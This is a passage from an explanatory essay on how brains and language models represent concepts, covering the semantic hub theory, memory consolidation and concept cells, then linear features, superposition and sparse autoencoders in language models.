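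Lambon Ralph argues that direct connections between the spokes would not be enough, because people rarely meet all of a thing's properties at once. They see birds fly on one occasion and find eggs on another. Appearance is also a poor guide to what things have in common. Coffee pots may be glass, copper or porcelain, and a teapot is still a teapot after it loses its lid. A system that relied on direct links between properties would struggle to generalise correctly. This is a good argument for some intermediate stage, but it doesn't establish that the stage is in one place.

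The fourth step, semantic control, depends on different tissue from the hub. People with semantic aphasia, usually after a stroke, seem to keep their knowledge but cannot adapt their use of it to the situation. Lambon Ralph gives the example of someone making a cheese and chutney sandwich. The person uses the same knife to open the packet, spread the butter and scoop out the chutney, and for most of these jobs has to ignore the use that first comes to mind, cutting. Evidence from patients, brain imaging and TMS suggests that semantic control depends on the prefrontal cortex and areas in the posterior temporal and parietal lobes.

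The word-selective neurons that Jamali and colleagues recorded were in the left prefrontal cortex, which most researchers believe controls the use of knowledge rather than storing it. The recordings are compatible with this view, because a neuron can carry information about a word's meaning while someone uses that meaning, even if the meaning is stored long-term elsewhere. These neurons' dependence on sentence context also fits a role in control.

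### Knowledge spread over the cortex

The hub theory extends a much older one. In the nineteenth century Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert proposed that a concept consists entirely of linked memories in sensory, motor and language regions. The taste of an apple would revive the memory of its colour, its name and how to peel it, with no central hub connecting them. *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge* points out that, on this theory, only damage throughout the cortex could impair every type of conceptual knowledge. Semantic dementia is a serious problem for that prediction.

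Much brain imaging evidence nevertheless supports the theory. Using knowledge of how things move, sound or look activates the regions that process motion, sound or appearance, although any such theory has to explain how people blind from birth know about colours. *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (Huth, de Heer and colleagues, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of how widely meaning is spread.

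Seven people, including two of the researchers, lay in an fMRI scanner and listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories from a radio programme. The team represented each word as a static embedding of 985 numbers. Each number measured how often the word occurred within 15 words of a particular common word, such as "above" or "mother", in a huge collection of books, Wikipedia pages and online comments. "Month" and "week" occur near similar words, so their embeddings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with −0.22 for "month" and "tall".

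For each voxel, the team then looked for weights that predicted its activity from the words:

predicted activity at time *t* = Σ *w*(*j*, *d*) × *x*(*j*, *t* − *d*)

Here *x*(*j*, *t* − *d*) is the value of the *j*th number for the words heard *d* seconds earlier, and *w*(*j*, *d*) is the weight for that number at that delay. The sum runs over all 985 numbers and over delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, because blood oxygen responds slowly. That makes 3,940 weights per voxel, and another 164 accounted for speech sounds and the rate of speech. With only about 3,700 scans to learn from, ordinary regression could have fitted the noise perfectly. The team used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

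quantity to minimise = Σ (actual activity − predicted activity)² + λ Σ *w*²

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. Huth and colleagues then tested the weights on a ten-minute story they had not used for fitting. The weights predicted activity in large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain.

Different parts of the cortex responded to different topics. The main contrast was between words about people and social life and words about places, numbers and physical qualities. Huth and colleagues combined the seven brains into an atlas with 77 areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right. In the parietal lobe, for example, an area that responds most to social words is next to areas that respond most to numerical, visual or tactile ones. The layout was similar across participants, though all of them had grown up in Western industrial societies.

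### What each side makes of the other's evidence

Supporters of a hub can accept nearly all of this atlas, since their account also spreads a concept's properties over the cortex. They object only to treating the lack of a hub in the atlas as evidence that there isn't one. The anterior temporal lobes lie close to air-filled spaces in the skull, which distort the scanner's magnetic field and weaken the signal. Huth and colleagues acknowledge this and say they probably missed some areas there.

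Scanning methods that avoid or correct the distortion detect activity in the region. According to Lambon Ralph, the region responds when people think about the meaning of words, pictures or sounds, but not during equally difficult tasks that do not involve meaning. Even with a perfect signal, Huth's method might miss a hub, because it identifies voxels that respond more to some topics than to others. If neurons for every topic were mixed together in the hub, each voxel there would respond to all topics about equally.

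Critics of the hub theory dispute that semantic dementia damages all knowledge alike. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* notes that some patients lose their knowledge of words, objects and faces to different degrees, which would not obviously happen if a single store held all three. Patients with more damage on the left side of the brain tend to have more trouble with words, while those with more damage on the right tend to have more trouble with non-verbal knowledge, including knowledge of people.

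Lambon Ralph replies that the same damage should affect words more than pictures, because the sound of the word "piano" gives no clue to what a piano is, whereas a piano's shape gives some. The left anterior temporal lobe also has stronger connections than the right to the regions that produce speech. Both explanations are reasonable, but an account that can explain either equal or unequal losses is harder to refute.

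Another proposal is that the disease mainly destroys visual knowledge stored nearby. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* cites two findings that support this proposal. Patients have particular difficulty describing what things look like, and some do worse with concrete words than with abstract ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. But damage to visual knowledge does not easily explain why someone would stop recognising a smell.

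A further difficulty is that some survivors of herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, have damage to the anterior temporal lobes but lose much more of their knowledge of living things than of man-made ones. Pobric and colleagues respond that these patients have more damage in the medial temporal lobe than people with semantic dementia do.

There may be more than one hub. *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings* describes a proposal that parietal regions also bring together information from the senses, action and emotion. In *Modality Agnostic Representations Widespread Across Cortex* (2025), researchers trained decoders on brain scans of people who viewed images and read captions, and found patterns common to both in many parts of the cortex.

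In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) write that it is widely accepted that each concept involves several cortical regions, but controversial how the brain binds them into one concept. Semantic dementia does seem to rule out the strictest form of the nineteenth-century theory, though.

Researchers don't yet know whether the binding happens mainly in the anterior temporal lobes or in several places, or whether the hub has a clear boundary. Recent high-resolution scans suggest that the hub has no clear boundary, since they show a gradual change within the region from perceptual properties at the back to more abstract ones at the front.

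Recordings from single neurons could help settle this, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe those from the human anterior temporal lobe as scarce. Researchers have recorded more in nearby cortex, where they have found some neurons that respond more to faces than to other things, and others that respond more to scenes. It is therefore unclear whether a neuron in the proposed hub responds to a few particular things, as a concept cell does, or takes part in the patterns for many.

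### Knowledge without language

General knowledge is distinct from knowledge of language, and brain damage can impair one without the other. The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that work closely together. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, review evidence that it responds selectively to language, whether people hear, read or produce it.

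Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, tested two men, S.A. and P.R., with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension. Strokes or infection had destroyed most of the language areas in their left hemispheres. Neither could name any of 60 pictures aloud. In one task, they judged whether a drawing showed a plausible event, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, or an implausible one, such as a criminal arresting a police officer. In another, they saw the same drawings and judged whether a sentence correctly described who was doing what to whom. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tasks.

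| | Plausibility of drawings | Matching sentences to drawings |
|---|---|---|
| S.A. | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| P.R. | 84.6% | 46.4% |
| Healthy people of similar age (average) | 95.7% | 98.3% |

To judge the drawings, the men had to recognise the people, work out who was acting on whom, and compare the event with what they knew of the world. They could do this even though they could not understand a simple sentence about the event. They also did well on a test of which objects belong together, scoring 50 and 47 out of 52. These results show that people can reason about events without a working grasp of grammar. However, both men could still match most single words to pictures, so their remaining word knowledge may have helped.

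Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, asked 11 people with aphasia to pick out the members of a category, such as objects that hold water, from a grid of 20 photographs. The participants scored between 89% and 100%, but selecting nothing would have scored 80%, because only four photographs in each grid belonged to the category. In a second experiment, three of five people with severe difficulty in naming had trouble with categories based on one property, such as yellow things. Benn and colleagues suspect that damage to neighbouring control regions caused this trouble. Their scans of healthy people showed little activity in the language network during the task.

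Semantic dementia shows the reverse pattern, in which patients gradually lose general knowledge but still speak fluently and grammatically. Lambon Ralph also recalls an extreme case from the neurologist Norman Geschwind, in which a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning could still repeat what people said and even learn new songs, but understood very little. Together these cases strongly suggest that language and general knowledge depend on largely different brain tissue. The separation is incomplete, since the language network includes an area in the left anterior temporal lobe.

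S.A. and P.R. understood the drawings without most of their language network. When Ivanova and colleagues scanned 21 healthy people during the plausibility task, that network was active for drawings as well as sentences, though less so. From the scans alone, one could easily have wrongly concluded that people need the network to understand the drawings.

This affects which part of the brain researchers should compare with a language model. Many comparisons have used the language network, which makes sense for studying how people and models process sentences. To compare concepts, researchers also need regions that respond in similar ways to a sentence and a picture with the same meaning. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports that models can predict activity in such regions. The anterior temporal lobe is an obvious candidate, but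 ordinary fMRI scans produce some of their poorest data there.

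## How the brain forms a new concept

H.M. could not form new memories of events, and he also lost many memories from the weeks and months before his operation, but his older ones survived. So a memory seems to depend on the medial temporal lobe at first, and less as time passes. The theory of complementary learning systems explains this as a side effect of how people build general knowledge. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores single experiences quickly, and the cortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common.

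### Two systems that learn at different speeds

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out the theory in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. By "neocortex" they mean roughly the cortex outside the medial temporal lobe. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) credit David Marr with some of the ideas behind the theory.

Suppose a girl who knows robins and sparrows sees her first penguin, swimming in a tank at the zoo. The sight of the bird, the smell of fish and the word "penguin" produce a pattern of activity across her cortex. The activity slightly changes the synapses there, the connections between neurons, but not enough for her to recall the penguin the next day. A compressed version of the pattern also reaches the hippocampus, where only a few neurons become active but the synapses between them change a lot.

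The next day her brother says "penguin". The word reactivates part of the hippocampal pattern, and the strengthened synapses activate the rest of it. Pathways back to the cortex then restore something like the original activity, and she remembers the bird in the tank.

The hippocampus can also restore the pattern while the girl rests or sleeps, which researchers call replay. Each replay changes the cortical synapses a little more, until the cortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus. This gradual process is called consolidation. Whatever recurs across replays, picture books and later visits changes the cortex most, so she may know that penguins swim long after she has forgotten the trip to the zoo.

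Experiments on animals support a gradual change of this kind. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience later performed as if the experience had never happened. Rats with later damage did much better, whereas fading with time should have made the older memories weaker. In people with severe amnesia, memory loss can reach back 15 years or more.

### Why one fast learner would overwrite what it knew

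Simulations suggest that a single system that learned everything quickly would keep losing what it had already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained an artificial neural network on a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then on a second list that gave the same first words new partners, such as "locomotive" and "banana". People who learn both lists still recall more than half of the first after mastering the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

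A small example with made-up numbers shows how it happens. Suppose a network judges whether a bird can fly by adding two weights, one that all birds share and one for the species. The correct answer is 1 for birds that fly and 0 for birds that don't. After each example, the network adjusts both weights it used:

change in weight = learning rate × (correct answer − network's answer)

At first the shared weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the network expects every bird to fly. It then learns about penguins, either from penguins alone or from penguins and robins in turn:

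| | Shared weight | Robin weight | Penguin weight | Answer for robins | Answer for penguins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After penguins alone | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After penguins and robins in turn | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1 | 0 |

Training the network on penguins alone lowers the weight that penguins and robins share, so its answer for robins falls too. A lower learning rate would only delay this. If training alternates between the two birds, each robin example partly restores the shared weight, and the network ends up right about both. McClelland and colleagues call this interleaved learning. They argue that it works best when each example changes the weights only slightly, because then no single example has much influence on weights that many things share.

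They showed the same effect in a larger network that David Rumelhart had designed. It learned facts about eight plants and animals, for example that a robin can fly. A middle layer of eight units produced a pattern for each plant or animal. After 25 passes through the facts, the patterns were not grouped sensibly, and the oak's was closer to the canary's than to the pine's. After 200 passes, the patterns for plants had separated from those for animals. After 500, trees had also separated from flowers, and birds from fish.

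This is the reverse of the order in which people with semantic dementia lose distinctions. It also resembles a finding by Frank Keil, who asked children whether it was silly to say things like "This chair is an hour long". The youngest distinguished only two or three broad kinds of thing, and older children distinguished more. The network's facts included statements such as "a robin is a bird", which gave it some help.

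McClelland and colleagues then taught the trained network that penguins swim and cannot fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network took longer to learn them but kept almost all of its earlier knowledge intact.

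The girl at the zoo saw only one penguin, so her experience did not provide this mixture. In the theory, the hippocampus provides it by replaying the penguin among her other experiences. The hippocampus can learn quickly without much interference because its code is sparse, meaning that two memories share few active neurons. But a system that keeps experiences so separate is poor at generalising, since what it learns about robins changes few of the synapses it would use for sparrows. This trade-off is the theory's main argument for having two systems.

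### New associations within minutes

The theory requires some neurons in the medial temporal lobe to change after one or a few experiences. *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2015) tested this in 14 epilepsy patients. The researchers first looked for neurons that responded to a picture of a particular person or landmark. They then paired each picture with one that the neuron did not respond to, and made a composite image of the person in front of the landmark. Patients learned which person went with which landmark, and the researchers compared each neuron's responses to the separate pictures before and after learning. A session took about half an hour.

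One neuron in the hippocampus fired 13.1 times per second when a patient saw a picture of a relative and 3.6 times per second for the Eiffel Tower, which was no more than its resting rate. The patient then saw a composite image of the two and learned the pairing after one viewing. From then on, the neuron fired an average of 7.6 times per second for a picture of the Eiffel Tower by itself, while its response to other landmarks fell slightly.

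Of the 613 units the team recorded, 51 responded to a picture before learning. Twenty-one of these also began to respond to the picture newly paired with it, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Their firing increased abruptly when the patient learned the pairing. Among the 562 units that had not responded before, no more gained a response than expected by chance. So the new associations appeared mainly in neurons that already responded to one member of the pair.

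But the Eiffel Tower might have reminded the patient of the relative, in which case the neuron was still responding only to the relative. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that in about half the cases the new response came as quickly as the original one, so the neuron itself had changed. This is some evidence for their view, but small differences in timing are hard to detect in so few trials, and in the other cases a reminder is still a good explanation.

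These patients also knew both the person and the landmark already. The experiment shows how quickly the brain can connect two concepts, which is part of remembering an event, but not how it forms a new one.

### Replay during sleep

The first evidence for replay came from rats. By 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had recorded between 50 and 100 hippocampal neurons at once while rats explored. Neurons that fired together during exploration also fired together when the rats later rested or slept, but not when they slept before the exploration. The neurons fired together during sharp waves, which are bursts of hippocampal activity that last about a tenth of a second.

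Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in people. For *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, they recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. They found pictures that each patient's neurons responded to and made 6 to 12 of them into an illustrated story. Patients learned the story in the evening, retold it in order six times and then slept while the recording continued. The team counted 86 of the units as concept cells because they responded to one picture and to its written name.

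The team counted each neuron's spikes in quarter-second windows and calculated how closely the counts of two neurons rose and fell together. In slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, the average correlation was 0.039 for pairs of concept cells in the hippocampus and 0.018 for pairs of neurons that had similar firing rates but responded to none of the pictures. During ripples, the fast oscillations that accompany sharp waves, the average was 0.182 for the concept cell pairs and 0.040 for the other pairs.

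This is the most direct evidence so far that human concept cells take part in replay, but it comes from only 13 or 14 pairs of cells. The team compared concept cells for things in the story with neurons that responded to nothing in it. To show that the story made the difference, they would have needed to compare them with concept cells for things outside the story.

To find out whether the shared firing was new, Niediek and colleagues used a larger group of 114 pairs, including neurons that responded to a picture but not to its name. Pairs that fired together more during retelling also tended to fire together more in later slow-wave sleep, with a correlation of 0.20 across pairs. The correlation with the period before the experiment was similar, at 0.22, but it was not significant, probably because they could measure only 53 pairs at that stage. A second analysis, which split the pairs into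 two halves, showed no sign of a difference beforehand but had the same shortage of pairs. The neurons may therefore have tended to fire together before the patient heard the story.

The patients' neurons did not replay the story in order. When a rat's hippocampus replays a route, its neurons fire in the order the rat passed the places. Many pairs of neurons in the patients tended to fire in a particular order, but in the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep, that order matched the story for only 11 of 28 pairs, compared with 14 expected by chance. Niediek and colleagues suggest that a rat's brain can assign an existing sequence of neurons to the places along a new route. Concept cells already respond to particular things, so the brain cannot reassign them to fit a new story.

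The lack of order is a minor problem for a theory of concepts. To learn what penguins are, the girl's cortex needs to receive their properties repeatedly, but not necessarily in the order she first noticed them. A bigger problem is that the team recorded only in the medial temporal lobe, so they could not see whether the rest of the cortex learned anything from the replay.

Researchers also disagree about whether memories ever stop depending on the hippocampus. In the standard account, they eventually do. According to multiple trace theory, people always need the hippocampus to recall an event in detail, and only a factual summary can survive without it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that H.M. knew he had once had a birthday party but could not say where it was or who came. The dispute is mostly about memories of events, since in both accounts the cortex can hold general knowledge without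 the hippocampus.

### Learning which features matter

Learning a concept includes learning what to ignore. *Dynamic updating of hippocampal object representations reflects new conceptual knowledge* (Mack, Love and Preston, 2016) gives the example of a couple who are looking for a fashionable home when they find out that they are expecting a baby. The couple must now group the same houses by how well they suit a child.

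Mack and colleagues gave 23 volunteers in an fMRI scanner a simple version of this problem. The volunteers saw eight insects with thick or thin legs, thick or thin antennae, and a shovel-shaped or pincer-shaped mouth. They learned to sort the same insects in more than one way, each based on different features. If only the legs matter, two thick-legged insects should produce similar brain activity even when their mouths and antennae differ. If the mouth matters instead, the same two insects may belong in different groups.

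Patterns in the hippocampus changed in this way as the volunteers learned each task. According to UT Austin, where part of the team was based, the hippocampus works with the prefrontal cortex to build and update such knowledge. In 2020 the same three researchers reported that patterns in part of the prefrontal cortex also became simpler with learning, and more so when fewer features were relevant.

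*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Hristos Courellis and colleagues, 2024) reports related evidence from recordings of single neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex. Patients learned by trial and error how to respond to pictures, but the correct responses depended on a hidden rule that switched without warning. Someone who has discovered this can infer from one unexpected result that the correct responses to the other pictures have changed too.

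A group of neurons can represent such a rule in two ways. Suppose that under the first rule, a picture of a dog makes two neurons fire 4 and 1 times per second, and a picture of a car makes them fire 2 and 5 times. In an abstract code, switching to the second rule changes the firing in the same way for both pictures. For example, it might add 3 spikes per second to the first neuron, giving 7 and 1 for the dog and 5 and 5 for the car. A classifier that learned to recognise this change from the dog could recognise it for the car. In the other kind of code, each combination of rule and picture has an unrelated pattern. The neurons could still distinguish all four combinations, but learning the rule from the dog would not help a classifier recognise it for the car.

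Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, reports that the emergence of an abstract code in the hippocampus correlated with patients' ability to discover and use the hidden rule. This does not show that the code made the inference possible. Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, found that mice need part of the hippocampus to infer a hidden state when choosing between two options. This supports a causal role for the region, though not for the particular code Courellis describes.

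Both human studies complicate the original theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus keeps experiences apart and the cortex slowly finds what they share. In both studies, the hippocampus came to represent shared structure within a single experiment. It may form a quick, provisional version of a concept that the cortex later refines, or it may reflect what the prefrontal cortex has learned. Neither study shows which is true. Participants in both studies also applied concepts they already had, such as thick and thin, to a new rule.

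### Concepts as places on a map

In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats could work out shortcuts after exploring a maze. He suggested that they had a map of the maze in their heads. As *The hippocampus as a generative model* recounts, researchers later found support for this in place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex each fire at many spots, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor.

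In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens proposed that people use a similar code for concepts. Their volunteers learned about drawings of birds that differed in neck and leg length. Each bird can be treated as a point on a map with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other. When a bird's neck and legs grow by the same amount, the bird moves diagonally across the map.

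An fMRI scanner cannot detect single grid cells, but many grid cells have their hexagonal patterns aligned. Their combined activity should therefore be slightly higher when movement follows one of the pattern's six directions, which are 60 degrees apart. Researchers look for a signal of this form:

signal = average + *a* × cos[6(θ − φ)]

Here θ is the direction of movement on the map, φ is the orientation of the hexagonal pattern, and *a* is the strength of the effect. Constantinescu and colleagues found this signal in the entorhinal cortex and several other regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex.

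Other researchers have since reported grid-like signals for many kinds of material besides birds. *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations* (Haga, Oseki and Fukai, 2025) lists studies with pictures, smells, social relations, invented words and objects. But the spaces in these studies had two dimensions, and the experimenters usually chose the dimensions. Nobody knows which two dimensions would separate dogs from cats, or dogs from an abstract concept such as justice.

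Some studies in this field provide only indirect support for a grid-like code. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Forming cognitive maps for abstract spaces*, found more activity in the hippocampus and lateral prefrontal cortex while people explored an abstract space than while they used what they had learned. This suggests that the hippocampus helps people learn such spaces, but the same activity would also fit a code nothing like a grid.

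Haga and colleagues' own contribution is a computer model in which maps and concepts come from the same calculation. For any two states A and B, the model computes:

score = log(how often B follows soon after A ÷ how often B occurs overall)

The states can be places or words. If "senate" makes up one word in 10,000 overall but one in 1,000 shortly after "election", the ratio is 10 and the score is about 2.3. The model then compresses these scores into a much smaller set of units. When it learned from random walks around a simulated room, about 28% of its units had grid-like patterns. With a different constraint on the compression, the units resembled place cells. When it learned from Wikipedia text, many units responded to groups of related words, such as words about games or presidents.

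The model makes it plausible that one process could produce both kinds of neuron, but it does not show that the brain works this way. The units for words resembled concept cells rather than grid cells. There is fairly broad evidence that the brain uses map-like codes when people learn about things that vary along a few continuous dimensions, but little evidence that it stores most everyday concepts this way.

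### People who learn facts with a damaged hippocampus

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. One had been injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three had severe difficulty remembering everyday events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average.

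The condition, called developmental amnesia, is hard to explain with the theory of McClelland and colleagues, who had proposed that people initially depend on the hippocampal system to learn events, facts and concepts. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) instead defended Vargha-Khadem's conclusion that people need the hippocampus to remember their experiences but not to acquire factual knowledge.

Reorganisation of the brain after an injury in infancy cannot fully explain why some patients have poor memory for events but relatively good factual knowledge. Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin found this contrast in a study of 11 patients, whatever the age at which the damage occurred. *Developmental amnesia*, by Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues, included five patients who had been injured between the ages of 6 and 14. Even at those ages, though, a child's brain may adapt better than an adult's.

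A better defence of the theory is that the cortex can learn slowly without the hippocampus if the material is repeated often enough. Children hear many times, in between other facts, that Paris is in France, and the cortex needs this kind of interleaved learning. McClelland and colleagues note that even adults with profound amnesia gradually learn material they meet often. Such adults also judge as well as healthy people whether new items come from the same prototype as a set they studied earlier. The theory therefore already allowed for some category learning without the hippocampus.

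The extent of the damage may matter too. In developmental amnesia it seems to be limited to the hippocampus, whereas H.M.'s surgeons also removed much of the surrounding cortex. McClelland and colleagues suggested that this cortex might learn at an intermediate speed. If it does, it might be enough for learning facts at school.

These replies preserve the theory but give the hippocampus a smaller role in concepts. It probably speeds up learning, especially from a single experience, but people can build a large store of knowledge even when it is badly damaged. To measure how much speed the patients have lost, researchers need to count how many times a patient must encounter a new fact before remembering it, which ordinary school results don't show. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) discuss the factors that affect such learning, and how it differs from learning in people who become amnesic as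 adults, in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*.

### Synapses and infants

Neuroscientists understand one kind of synaptic change, long-term potentiation, fairly well. In this process, synapses grow stronger when many signals reach a neuron at almost the same time. Drugs that block it stop rats from learning new locations but leave intact what the rats have already learned. Most of this evidence comes from the hippocampus, though. In 1995 McClelland and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which signals control such changes in the cortex, where general knowledge is mainly stored.

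In people, researchers record spikes and have to guess what happens at the synapses. In Niediek's study, most pairs of neurons that fired with a reliable delay did so within 25 milliseconds of each other. That is close enough to alter a synapse, but the team says only that it hints at such changes. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* acknowledges a similar uncertainty about why a neuron fires more for something that a person later remembers. Learning may have made the neuron more excitable, or the neuron may have been more excitable already.

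Nobody can yet identify the synapses that make up someone's concept of a penguin. If the cortex works at all like Rumelhart's network, no synapse belongs to that concept alone, because the same synapses also help store what the person knows about robins and salmon.

Even less is known about how concepts first form. The volunteers and patients in the learning studies already had thousands of concepts, and Niediek's youngest patient was 20. They linked a familiar face to a familiar tower, or sorted insects by their legs, whereas a baby first has to form a concept of legs. Rumelhart's network is a limited guide to how babies do this, because it received a separate input for each kind of thing and the correct answer after every attempt, and a baby receives neither. Surgeons do not implant electrodes in healthy infants, so researchers cannot observe their neurons directly. Researchers therefore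 still do not know how a baby's cortex comes to treat a Labrador and a dachshund as the same kind of animal.

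## How a language model represents a concept

Researchers can read and change every activation in a language model, which gives them far better access to it than to an infant's brain. But a single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported in 2023 that one unit in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Most researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of numbers.

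### Directions in activation space

A direction is a fixed set of weights for combining the numbers in an activation. To get a reading, researchers multiply each number by its weight and add up the results:

reading = Σ (number in the activation × weight)

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the weights for "dog" were 0.6 and 0.8. An activation of (3, 4), which points the same way as the "dog" direction, would give a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. An activation of (4, −3), which is at right angles to that direction, would give 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent many concepts this way, with a reading that is high when the concept is relevant to the text and near zero otherwise. Researchers call a direction a feature if it corresponds to something interpretable.

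One way to find such a direction is subtraction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, records a model's activation just after a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words. The difference should be specific to dust.

There are good reasons to expect a language model to represent concepts as directions. Its final step uses directions, since it scores each possible next token by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation, with weights specific to that token. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a reason that applies to earlier layers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Many names could make basketball relevant to a text,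 and many later calculations could use that information, so it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for basketball.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a mathematical argument. They treat concepts as hidden factors behind a text, such as its topic or tense, and show that next-token training should lead to activations of roughly this form:

activation ≈ Σ (direction for a concept × log of the concept's probability given the text) + constant

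The result assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present, which isn't true of a sentence like "she waited by the bank". A hidden factor like tense is also much less than a concept in the full sense.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with 5,000 dimensions can have at most 5,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss basenjis, Byzantine coins and tax law probably represents more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

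The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Feature A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions.

| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
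| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for B and C. Replacing negative readings with zero, a standard operation in neural networks, gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both active, the same operation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. A part of the network that reads only A would get the same input if A were weakly active by itself. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none of them is active.

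So the arrangement works only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active half the time, independently of the others, then at least two are active in 57% of the cases where any are, and the readings are wrong. If each is active 1% of the time, this happens in only 1% of those cases, so a third feature can be stored with few errors. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small artificial networks kept a few features at right angles when features were often active, and packed in more as features became rarer.

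Real models have many more dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01 instead of 0.5. With 100 other features active, the overlaps partly cancel and typically shift a reading by about 0.1. With 10,000 active, they would shift it by about 1, as much as the signal. A model can therefore hold many features, but only if few are active for any one token. This sparse activity resembles the sparse code of concept cells, except that each feature is spread over most of the units in the layer.

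### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features overlap, researchers have to recover them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on millions of activations from the model. For each activation:

1. The first half of the autoencoder calculates a strength for every feature in a large dictionary, often many thousands, and sets negative strengths to zero.
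2. The second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features used:

quantity to minimise = Σ (activation − rebuilt activation)² + λ Σ strengths

Without the second term, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. If only one feature is active, its true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the best solution gives it a strength of 0.9. Many newer versions avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly.

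Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which features it should find, then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found features for DNA sequences, Arabic script and legal language in a very small model. A year later Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Such a feature looks much like a concept cell, but many others track grammar or formatting, which few people would count as concepts.

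### Where the dictionaries fail

The features found depend on the size of the dictionary. With a dictionary of 512 entries, Bricken's team found a single feature for base64, a way of encoding files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, they found three, including one mainly for digits. A larger dictionary can therefore split a concept that a smaller one kept whole, as well as add rarer concepts.

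The three-feature example shows one reason. Suppose the dictionary gains a fourth direction, D, halfway between A and B. When A and B are both active, the autoencoder can rebuild the activation in two ways. It can use A and B at a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, or D alone at a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. The second option has the lower penalty even if the model represents A and B separately. If A stands for "dog" and B for "brown", the dictionary may acquire a feature for brown dogs, and its "dog" feature may not activate when a brown dog appears. David Chanin and colleagues found gaps like this in 2024. One feature seemed to activate on words that begin with S but did not activate on "short", which had its own feature.

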